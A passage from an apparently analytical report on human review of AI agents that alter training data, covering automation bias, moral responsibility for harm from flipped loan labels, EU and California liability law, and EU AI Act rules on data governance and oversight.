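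For monitoring, a researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong before the agent assigns any labels. The plot can't catch everything, though. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. (The team did not actually watch its agents continuously, so this example is closer to a quick check of intermediate results than to live supervision.)

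When steering the agent, the scientists had to decide how much to tell it. A short prompt left it to make its own assumptions about method, but a detailed one could give away so much of the solution that the scientists had done the difficult part themselves. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, though the detailed one cost more to run.

Observation of this kind can show how an error gets past a check and give a lender specific things to look for. It can't show how often such errors happen or whether one form of oversight catches more of them than another. The team was also studying the agents' failures, so it probably looked harder for errors than an ordinary user would. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt an agent. Their cases make this advice plausible, but they did not compare organisations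 that follow it with those that don't.

### When the human label is wrong

So far this section has considered errors in the machine's suggestions. *RadOnc-GPT* (Holmes, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that reads patients' records at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, and labels whether cancer came back after treatment or whether radiation damaged the jawbone. The agent mainly used GPT-4o, now an old model.

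The study covered 895 patients. For 500 of them, the agent only had to retrieve basic facts. It got every demographic field right, and it got the treatment details right for 497 patients. It then labelled outcomes for the other 395, whose records specialists had already reviewed by hand. When the agent's label differed from the existing one, an oncologist decided which was right.

| Outcome | Patients | Agent's accuracy against the original labels | After the oncologist's review |
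|---|---|---|---|
| Jawbone damage | 233 | 84.5% | 95.2% |
| Prostate cancer recurrence | 80 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Head and neck cancer recurrence | 82 | 92.7% | 96.3% |
| All | 395 | 87.8% | 95.4% |

According to the paper's text, the human label was wrong in 30 of the 48 disagreements and the agent in 13, while five were impossible to settle. The paper's results table leaves the agent with 18 errors, which would reduce the human errors to 25. Either way, the human label was wrong more than half the time. Many of these errors came from outdated or incorrect documentation.

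The accuracy figures are probably too high, because nobody rechecked the 347 cases in which the agent and the original label agreed but could both have been wrong. Only one oncologist reviewed each set of disagreements. Holmes and colleagues also mention that the agent's written reasons made the review easier, so the oncologists may have found those reasons persuasive, just as the dermatologists found citations persuasive.

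Still, the result counts against a policy of keeping the old label whenever a reviewer is unsure. An earlier audit cited in the paper found that a head and neck cancer registry had recorded only 61 per cent of recurrences. A reviewer who rejects every doubtful change to such a registry will leave many mistakes in place. Reviewers have much more reason to accept a change when the agent has read the patient's notes, as RadOnc-GPT did, than when a label repair program has merely found that one borrower doesn't resemble the others.

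### Which review designs have support

In blind second labelling, a person labels the case from the original documents before seeing the agent's proposal. The evidence for it is good but indirect. Suggestions pulled the annotators' labels towards the model's, and a separately produced set of labels exposed errors in the cancer data. But none of these studies compared blind labelling with ordinary review on the same errors.

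Having reviewers answer first is also not enough by itself. The dermatologists had recorded their own answers first and still gave up 17 of the 48 that they should have kept. The lender would do better to store the first answer and send any disagreement to another person, who sees both labels but isn't told which came from the agent. If this takes too much time for all 2,000 flips, the lender could do it for a sample from each group of borrowers.

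Planted errors have the clearest support as a way to measure reviewers. The lender could mix 50 flips it knows are wrong into a month's batch, count how many the reviewer rejects, and remove the rest before training. The planted errors have to be as subtle as the real ones, or the reviewer will look better than they are. They should also include wrongly deleted records. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and the seven that no system found were all deletions. Human reviewers may do better, but they also have to notice what is missing.

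Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed is worth trying, given how much the programmers improved after feedback. The evidence for giving reviewers more time is weaker. Slower reviewers did better in some comparisons, but none of these experiments showed that reviewers randomly assigned a longer deadline caught more errors. A small bonus did not help in the one experiment here that offered it.

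Other designs are still only recommendations. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the machine's answers and another correct them, so that rejecting an answer creates no extra work for the person who rejects it. Giving reviewers the authority to reject a change or stop a batch also has no experimental support here, but the argument for it hardly needs an experiment. A reviewer who finds the designer's ledger and sees that the label is wrong can't protect anyone without the power to stop the retraining.

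## Who is answerable when a change causes harm

The hypothetical lender's reviewer reads 300 of the month's 20,000 changes, finds no errors and approves the batch. In that batch, the agent had changed 110 freelancers' loans, including the designer's, from "repaid" to "defaulted", although all 110 borrowers had repaid. The retrained model rejects a freelance photographer whom the old one would have approved, and the photographer borrows elsewhere at a higher rate.

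When a change causes harm, everyone involved can blame someone else. The vendor sold the agent but didn't run it, the reviewer followed the sampling plan, and the executive in charge relied on the reviewer. Philosophers disagree about whether nobody is responsible in such a case or it is just hard to work out who is.

### The responsibility gap

People usually hold someone responsible for an action only if that person knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applied this condition to machines that learn. With an ordinary product, the operating instructions transfer control from the maker to the user because they specify what the product will do. For example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the maker is responsible if it explodes.

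A machine that changes its own rules while in use doesn't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns from the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting. The owner gave no command that caused the delay, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve the blame. He also doubts that supervision can solve the problem, because a machine may have more information than its operator or work too fast to follow, and because the machines would be unnecessary if an expert could watch every one.

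The lender's agent fits this description less well than the elevator does. It works in monthly batches, so the lender can hold its output until someone tests it, and approving every label flip would take only about 67 hours a month. The lender lacks control over individual flips mainly because it chose not to pay for that review. A real gap is more likely if the flips harm a group that is missing from the lender's records, because no reasonable test would then have revealed the problem.

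### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. Here people did have control, but so many of them contributed to the harm that it's hard to tell who was at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the idea to machine learning. One team chooses the data, another defines the task, others train and compare models, and yet others monitor the chosen model. Many systems also include a model that many people at a different company helped train.

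Better records would help with the problem of many hands, and Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the harm as a technical challenge that people can meet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data to the final effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Matthias's gap needs a different remedy because it would remain even if the records were perfect.

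Nissenbaum also warned that developers excuse errors as unavoidable "bugs". Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. If a skin cancer program is 94 per cent accurate, its developers can describe any single misdiagnosis as expected. Similarly, a vendor that promises 94 per cent of label repairs will be right has allowed for 120 errors in 2,000 flips. The 110 wrong flips are within that allowance, although every one concerns a freelancer.

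### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies cases in which a person who had little control is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main examples are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Managers had known about clogged filters for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors.

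On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misread the situation. The plane hit the sea about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish argues that the attention to operators and pilots hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators, but doesn't claim that the operators or pilots made no mistakes.

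The paper's counterexample may be closer to the lender's case. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

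Bad label flips also come to light slowly, so the press is unlikely to pursue the lender's reviewer. An internal inquiry still might, particularly if the reviewer signed the sample and nobody signed the decision to sample so few records. Elish's cases show how this can happen, but not how often. They concern public perceptions of blame, mostly in the US, rather than legal liability.

### When a person is really in control

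*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that a system must meet to remain under human control. The paper starts from the debate about autonomous weapons, but the conditions are meant to apply more widely.

Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its behaviour would change if they changed. One program that correctly told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies did not meet this condition, because it had learned to look for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

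The label repair program fails in the same way. The lender wants to change a label when it misstates what the borrower did, but the program doesn't check the payment ledger. It changes the designer's label to "defaulted" because the designer resembles people who defaulted, whether or not the designer repaid. A rule that checks the ledger first would meet the condition much better, even if nobody watched it run.

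The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

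The same could happen at the lender. The vendor's engineers know that label repair works poorly for unusual borrowers and assume that customers check for this. The lender's head of credit risk expects to answer to the supervisor, but takes "suspected clerical error" to mean that the agent has looked at the documents. Unlike Matthias's gap, this one can be closed. The vendor could explain the weakness, and the lender could train the person who approves the rule.

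Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A lender that deliberately used label flips to exclude freelancers would still have full control of its agent.

### The decision to delegate

Matthias looks for control at the moment the machine acts. But somebody decided earlier to give the machine the task, knowing it would act unsupervised, and that was an ordinary human decision. Philosophers reason the same way about a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

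Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, develops this into a reply to Matthias, arguing that responsibility lies with the people who took part in the decision to delegate, even if none of them foresaw the particular harm. They include the person who uses the system and those who designed, constrained and approved it for that purpose. Porter treats blame separately, holding that these people also deserve it if they were negligent or if the system's purpose did not justify the risk to others. Wood (2024) similarly argues that, with autonomous weapons, some people are nearly always plainly responsible for the decision to deploy them and for what follows.

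Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsible people, not a responsibility gap. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. In Kiener's example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to walk away, though the explanation may only be that the driver took every care and still hit the child. Adding more contributors doesn't weaken anyone's duty to answer, although a larger contribution may make that duty stronger.

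The delegation argument works well against the lender, which decided when to run the agent, which labels it could change and whether to hold its output. The lender could also have used February's model for another month. This weakens a reply Matthias could make, that nobody really has a choice because society can't do without learning machines, though the reply is plausible for the elevators in a 90-floor tower. It's less clear whether the argument applies to people lower in the hierarchy. An engineer who installed the agent on a manager's orders also took part in the delegation, but may have had no power to stop it.

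Abundance has a practical cost too. The photographer could ask a dozen people for an explanation and get twelve partial ones.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, because machines can relieve people of some painful choices between conflicting moral considerations. The designer's label is a poor example of such a choice, since the payment ledger contains the right answer. Deciding whether to equalise the labels of two groups is more painful, but the affected applicants have good reason to want a named person to defend the decision.

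### Six parties to one bad batch

How much the lender can fairly expect of each party depends on what that party could foresee, prevent, detect and repair. Two others contributed to the harm besides the vendor, the reviewer and the executive. A credit-data company supplied records that showed some freelancers' lump-sum payments as missed instalments, which made freelancers look riskier. An engineer at the lender told the agent to maximise the model's overall accuracy.

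| Party | Foresee | Prevent | Detect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's vendor | The general weakness | Offer label repair as proposals only | Only with access to the lender's data | The program |
| Data supplier | Harm from its own errors | Check its records | Complaints, audits | Its records |
| Engineer | That an average can hide a small group | Set a limit for each group | Count flips by group | Data and model, with permission |
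| Reviewer | Very little | Reject the batch, if allowed | About half the time | Nothing alone |
| Executive | That a small sample says little about small groups | Require approval of each flip | Ask for figures by group | Order a rollback |
| Lender | Everything its staff could | Refuse to run the agent | Test the whole batch | Data, model and refused applications |

The vendor knows the most about label repair in general but the least about this lender's borrowers, so it should answer mainly for the default settings and the warnings. Even Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly disclosing its dangers. The data supplier is responsible for the wrong instalment records, but it bears little responsibility for the flipped labels unless it knew that customers would run its data through a program that rewrites labels.

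The agent did what the engineer asked. But an engineer who sets overall accuracy as the goal should know that a high score can hide harm to a group as small as the freelancers. If the engineer raised the problem and a manager dismissed it, most of the responsibility moves to the manager.

The reviewer's position is the weakest, because even a careful check could easily miss all 110 wrong flips. A random sample of 300 has a 19 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the reviewer also catches only 39 per cent of the wrong flips in the sample, which is the share of hidden faults that programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the chance of finding nothing rises to about 52 per cent. It's fair to ask whether the reviewer examined the 300 records properly, but blaming them for the whole batch would largely mean blaming them for bad luck.

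The executive chose this sample over a review of every flip. Nobody could expect the executive to foresee the mistake about the designer, but the sampling plan showed that only about six freelancers' records would be checked. Saying that the executive "accepted the risk" is misleading, because most of the risk fell on applicants who knew nothing about it.

Only the lender could do all four things, and only the lender has the refused applications and can score them again. It should therefore explain the refusal to the photographer and put it right. It can do this without first finding the individual at fault, and can pursue the vendor or the supplier afterwards. The law often works in a similar way. For example, employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work.

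### Why causation is hard to prove

A court normally asks whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's mistake. Suppose the photographer would have scored +0.020 on correct data, above the lender's cut-off of zero, but the supplier's errors and the agent's flips both lowered the score.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the supplier's errors | −0.012 | −0.030 |
| Effect of the agent's flips | −0.012 | −0.022 |
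| Actual score | −0.004, refused | −0.032, refused |
| Score without the supplier's errors | +0.008, approved | −0.002, refused |
| Score without the flips | +0.008, approved | −0.010, refused |

In the first case, both mistakes pass the test, because correcting either would have got the photographer the loan. In the second, neither passes. The supplier can truthfully say that the flips alone would have led to a refusal, and the vendor can say the same about the supplier's errors. Kiener would hold the supplier and the vendor answerable in both cases.

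Courts have made exceptions for some problems of this kind. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly and the injured man could not prove whose shot hit him. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the hunters. But a claimant can't count on such an exception, and data changes create further obstacles. The wrong labels belong to other people's loans, so the photographer has no reason to suspect them. Only the lender can retrain the model on the old data and compare the scores, and only if it kept that data. The photographer would also have to show how much the refusal cost, for example from the interest on the other loan.

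### Product liability in the European Union

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while the old directive of 1985 still governs earlier ones. (If a country misses the deadline, claimants can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.)

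The new directive would not help the photographer. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough for a claim.

A patient could have a claim for the same kind of data error. Suppose a company launches a tumour-detection program in 2027, after its software agent wrongly changed "tumour present" to "no tumour" on training scans of an unusual tissue type. The program misses a patient's tumour, and the delay in treatment makes the illness worse.

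Software counts as a product under the directive, whether the hospital installs it or uses it over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Information is not a product, so a company that sold the developer a bad set of scans may escape liability. But a continuous supply of data that the program needs to perform its functions can count as a component.

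The rules on updates matter most for data changes. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. If the program was sound at launch but later retraining on altered labels made it miss tumours, the company can't avoid liability by showing that the original version was sound. If the hospital substantially modifies the program outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service, it may count as the manufacturer.

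Manufacturers have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries can restrict this defence. A developer that used automatic label repair would struggle to rely on it, because Northcutt and colleagues published their method's assumption about errors in 2019, and it is foreseeable that a label repair program could ignore unusual cases.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link. A missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, because the test is the safety people are entitled to expect, and no detection program finds every tumour. A drop in detection for one tissue type after the changes to the labels would be much better evidence.

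The directive makes such evidence easier to get. Once the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its logs of data changes. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

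In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. This could have helped people with financial losses or discrimination claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. An applicant like the photographer therefore has to rely on national liability law, data protection law or discrimination law.

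### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm they are being sued over. Neither the vendor nor the lender could therefore use the agent's autonomy as a defence.

AB 316 creates no new right to sue, so the photographer would still have to prove a claim on an existing legal ground, such as negligence. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The lender could argue that the photographer would have been refused anyway, or that most of the fault lies with the vendor.

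Part of Matthias's argument also remains valid as a claim about foreseeability. The lender can argue that a careful lender could not have foreseen flips like these, though it can't argue that the agent flipped the labels by itself. Courts will have to distinguish the two arguments. In this case the foreseeability argument would be weak, because a simple count of the flips by group would have revealed the pattern before training.

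### What contracts can and cannot shift

Contracts can determine which company finally bears a loss. The vendor might promise to reimburse the lender for claims caused by faulty label repairs, and the data supplier might guarantee the accuracy of its records, but software contracts often limit such promises. Suppose the lender pays refused applicants $3 million in compensation, but its contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or $200,000. The lender then bears at least $2.8 million, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. In 1996, Nissenbaum listed "ownership without liability" among the barriers to accountability, referring to software licences that deny responsibility.

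A contract between the vendor and the lender doesn't bind the photographer, who never signed it. Under the new EU directive, manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. They can seek repayment from one another, unless a manufacturer has agreed in advance not to pursue a small company that supplied a defective software component. California law doesn't enforce contract terms that exempt companies from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. AB 316 lets companies agree on who pays, but they can't use that agreement to bring back the barred defence.

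The lender also remains accountable to its supervisor, whatever its contract with the vendor says. The supervisor can still ask the lender why it let an agent change 2,000 repayment labels. To make sure it can answer, the lender can use the contract to require the vendor to announce changes to the repair rules, preserve the original labels, allow audits and help with a rollback. If the vendor is small, these terms may be worth more to the lender than a promise of full reimbursement that the vendor could not keep without going bankrupt.

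## European Union rules on data preparation and oversight

Liability law helps people only after a harm has occurred, whereas the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets requirements in advance, including some for the training data of "high-risk" AI systems. Companies don't have to meet these yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them by 12 to 16 months through Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's amended text.

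### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk either because it has one of the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, or because it is a product (or a safety component of one) that needs an outside assessment under a law in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation.

| Domain | High-risk uses | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
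| Healthcare | Emergency triage; eligibility for public healthcare | 2 December 2027 |
| Lending | Judging individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud | 2 December 2027 |
| Recruitment | Targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | 2 December 2027 |
| Public benefits | Deciding eligibility; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits | 2 December 2027 |

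Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, even if a person checks each result, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. The Commission closed its consultation on the draft in July 2026. Business groups warned that the draft could make too many systems high-risk, as Borak reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026).

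The position of medical devices is less settled. The July amendments moved machinery into Section B of Annex I but did not move medical devices. A separate proposal, described in the European Commission's January presentation *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), would move the medical device laws there too. Most of the AI Act would then no longer apply directly to these devices, and the device laws would have to include equivalent rules where necessary.

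If the hypothetical lender operates in the EU, it is both the provider and the deployer, because it builds its own credit model and uses it under its own name. If it had bought a finished model, it would be only a deployer. A deployer's duty under Article 26(4) covers the input data it controls, such as applicants' details, not the training data.

### What the Act requires for training data

Article 10 requires suitable "data governance and management practices" for training data. Under Article 10(2)(c), these must cover preparation steps such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating and enrichment. These steps clearly include filling in missing incomes, replacing outliers and flipping repayment labels. The list doesn't mention reweighting, but its items are only examples, and Article 10(2)(a) separately covers design choices.

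The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. The lender might write that "defaulted" means three missed payments, and that its label repair program assumes errors are equally likely for all borrowers. Writing down the second assumption could lead someone to question it.

Article 10(3) requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. This gives the lender a reason to clean its data, but also to be careful, because an agent that deletes freelancers' unusual records may make the dataset less representative while making it look tidier.

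Points (f) and (g) of Article 10(2) require the provider to look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Point (f) stresses cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens with the lender's label repair program because it relies on last month's model.

Article 15(4) contains a stricter rule on such feedback loops. Providers must eliminate the risk of biased outputs feeding back into the system, or reduce it as far as possible. But the rule covers only systems that "continue to learn" after launch, and the Act doesn't define that phrase. The lender could argue that its model is fixed between monthly retrainings and so doesn't continue to learn. Even if the argument succeeded, Article 10(2)(f) would still apply.

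The technical documentation must describe where the data came from and how the provider labelled and cleaned them, including any outlier detection. Annex IV also requires test reports to be dated and signed by the people responsible, but the Act has no equivalent rule for individual data changes. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither retention rule expressly covers the original labels, which the lender would need to undo a bad batch of changes.

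Article 17(1)(f) requires providers to have procedures for data management, including labelling, filtering and retention. Article 17(1)(m) also requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for each of these procedures. A company that sells recruitment software would therefore have to decide who is responsible for its label repairs. Article 17(4) allows a bank to rely largely on the internal governance rules in financial services law instead, but the bank must still comply with Article 10.

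Providers of credit, recruitment and benefits systems assess their own compliance with these requirements. Medical devices get more outside scrutiny from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products and can demand full access to the training data where its work requires it. If the body finds the data inadequate, it has to explain why, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. An outside expert might therefore examine a tumour program's altered labels, while the lender's own staff would vouch for its loan data.

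Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission had wanted to start the high-risk rules only once standards and guidance were available, as Schnurr explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, though they cited the late standards as a reason for the delay. The rules will therefore start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. (The Commission can adopt its own specifications if the standards fail to appear.)

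### Sensitive data for finding bias

To find out whether label repair harms an ethnic minority, the lender needs to know which borrowers belong to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally prohibits using "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 4a of the AI Act allows their use when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex, age and freelance status are not special categories, so the lender doesn't need Article 4a to count label flips among freelancers.

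Article 4a replaced a similar rule that covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new version also covers deployers, and providers of other AI systems, if the bias could cause serious harm of the kinds listed in Article 10(2)(f). It doesn't oblige them to look for bias. The article already applies, so the lender can start testing before December 2027.

The lender must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job. It must limit reuse, control and document access, and record why it needed the sensitive data. Two further conditions are awkward for automated pipelines:

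- The lender can't transmit the data to other parties or give them access. This makes it hard to use an agent that runs on a vendor's servers.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If its change log records each borrower's ethnic origin, the lender could lose the evidence of which groups a batch affected. It could keep anonymous totals instead, such as the number of flips in each group.

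The Commission has also proposed adding Article 9(2)(k) to the GDPR. According to its January presentation, this exemption would cover sensitive data that a developer doesn't need but that remain in an AI system's data, such as a mention of someone's religion in a file of loan correspondence. It would not replace Article 4a, which covers sensitive data that the developer does need.

### Whether human oversight covers data preparation

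Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Lawyers could read this in two ways.

On the narrow reading, the duty begins when the lender starts scoring applicants. Article 14(4) lists what an overseer must be able to do, such as monitor the system, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. All of this concerns a system in operation. Article 10 covers data preparation but doesn't mention a human reviewer. When the legislators wanted a specific human check, they wrote it into the Act. For example, Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for changes to labels.

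The broader reading relies on the lender's model already being in use when the agent prepares the next month's data. Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers must be able to detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". If the model starts refusing freelancers because of 110 flipped labels, an overseer who sees only the scores may notice the refusals but can't find the cause. Under Article 14(3), providers are also expected to build oversight measures into the system before launch where feasible, and an approval gate for new data could be one of them.

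This reading is stronger if the agent and the credit model count as one system. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines cover interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. If the agent counts as a separate system, Article 14 probably doesn't apply to it, because its purpose is to clean data, not to assess creditworthiness.

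The narrow reading fits the text better for the first version of a model, since nobody is using the model while the lender prepares its data. For monthly retraining, the broader reading is plausible, but it wouldn't require a person to approve every change. Oversight has to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A lender could argue that automatic tests, a stratified sample and a manager with the power to stop the retraining are enough. The high-risk requirements don't apply yet, so the courts haven't had a chance to settle the question.

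Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, which is when most data preparation happens. A sensible reading is that the lender can experiment freely with an unreleased model, but must show that the data met the requirements if it puts the model into service. If the exemption excused everything that happened before launch, Article 10, which requires providers to develop high-risk systems on suitable data, would have almost no effect.

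Schnurr discusses the harder case of a developer testing an update on some of its real users. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. If the lender let its retrained model decide 5 per cent of new applications as a trial, it would probably have to follow Article 60's separate rules for such tests. It could avoid this requirement by comparing the old and new models on past applicants instead.

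### Automation bias in the Act

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first that any EU law has explicitly mentioned.

They criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Its causes include working conditions as well as software design, and the provider has little control over the deployer's workload or targets. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them (Article 26(2)), but the Act doesn't expressly require it to counter automation bias.

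The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, an authority would need to know the right decision, which is often unknown. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on over-reliance. Authorities could then at least check, for example, whether a provider had tested its screens with real users.

Article 14(4)(b) leaves another gap for data changes. It concerns awareness of reliance on the output of a high-risk system, but the person who approves label flips relies on the agent, which may not be a high-risk system. Awareness may not help much anyway, since the programmers in the earlier experiment missed most silent faults despite a warning that the tests were limited.

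The July amendments also softened the general duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, as far as they could. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### When retraining counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

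For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) makes the first part of the test more concrete. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Suppose the lender's documentation provides for monthly retraining with version 4.2 of its label repair rule, and for cancelling the update if the equal opportunity gap exceeds 6 points. (This assumes that monthly retraining counts as continued learning, or at least as a planned change.)

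| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Retraining with rule 4.2; gap stays at 5 points | Planned, so not substantial |
| Retraining with rule 4.2; gap rises to 12 points, but the lender uses the model anyway | Outside the plan, so probably substantial |
| A new rule flips many more labels; gap stays at 5 points | Unplanned, but substantial only if it affects compliance |
| Using the credit model to screen job applicants | New purpose, so substantial |

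The lender set the 6-point limit itself. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the Act gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is unacceptable. A provider can therefore reduce its later work by describing a wide range of changes in the first assessment, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice. However, a provider that takes the assessment seriously has to test more at the start if it describes a wider range.

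Schnurr applies the test to a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to pick employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, that is likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is much less clear if the retailer only retrains the program on the past year's applications and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples for such cases. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank, and had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from clear limits on reassessment. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

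Changing one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, retraining a hospital program that estimates surgical risk on newer patients makes it more accurate for elderly people. A second program uses those risk scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The new scores have a different distribution, so the alarms may become less reliable. Because the first provider planned its update and the second changed nothing, the rules may not require a new assessment of either program.

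If the lender launches its model before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if the lender makes "significant changes" to the model's design after that date. Recital 177 of the Act treats this as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The test is difficult to apply to an older model because there is no first assessment to show which changes the provider planned. This exemption also gives the lender an incentive to launch early and describe every later data change as routine. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

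### Who becomes the provider

If the lender buys its credit model from another company and retrains it on data that its own agent has altered, the retraining may be a substantial modification. In that case, Article 25(1)(b) makes the lender the provider, and it takes on the duties for documentation, data governance and assessment. Under Article 25(1)(c), an employer also becomes the provider if it turns a general-purpose AI system into a tool for sifting CVs.

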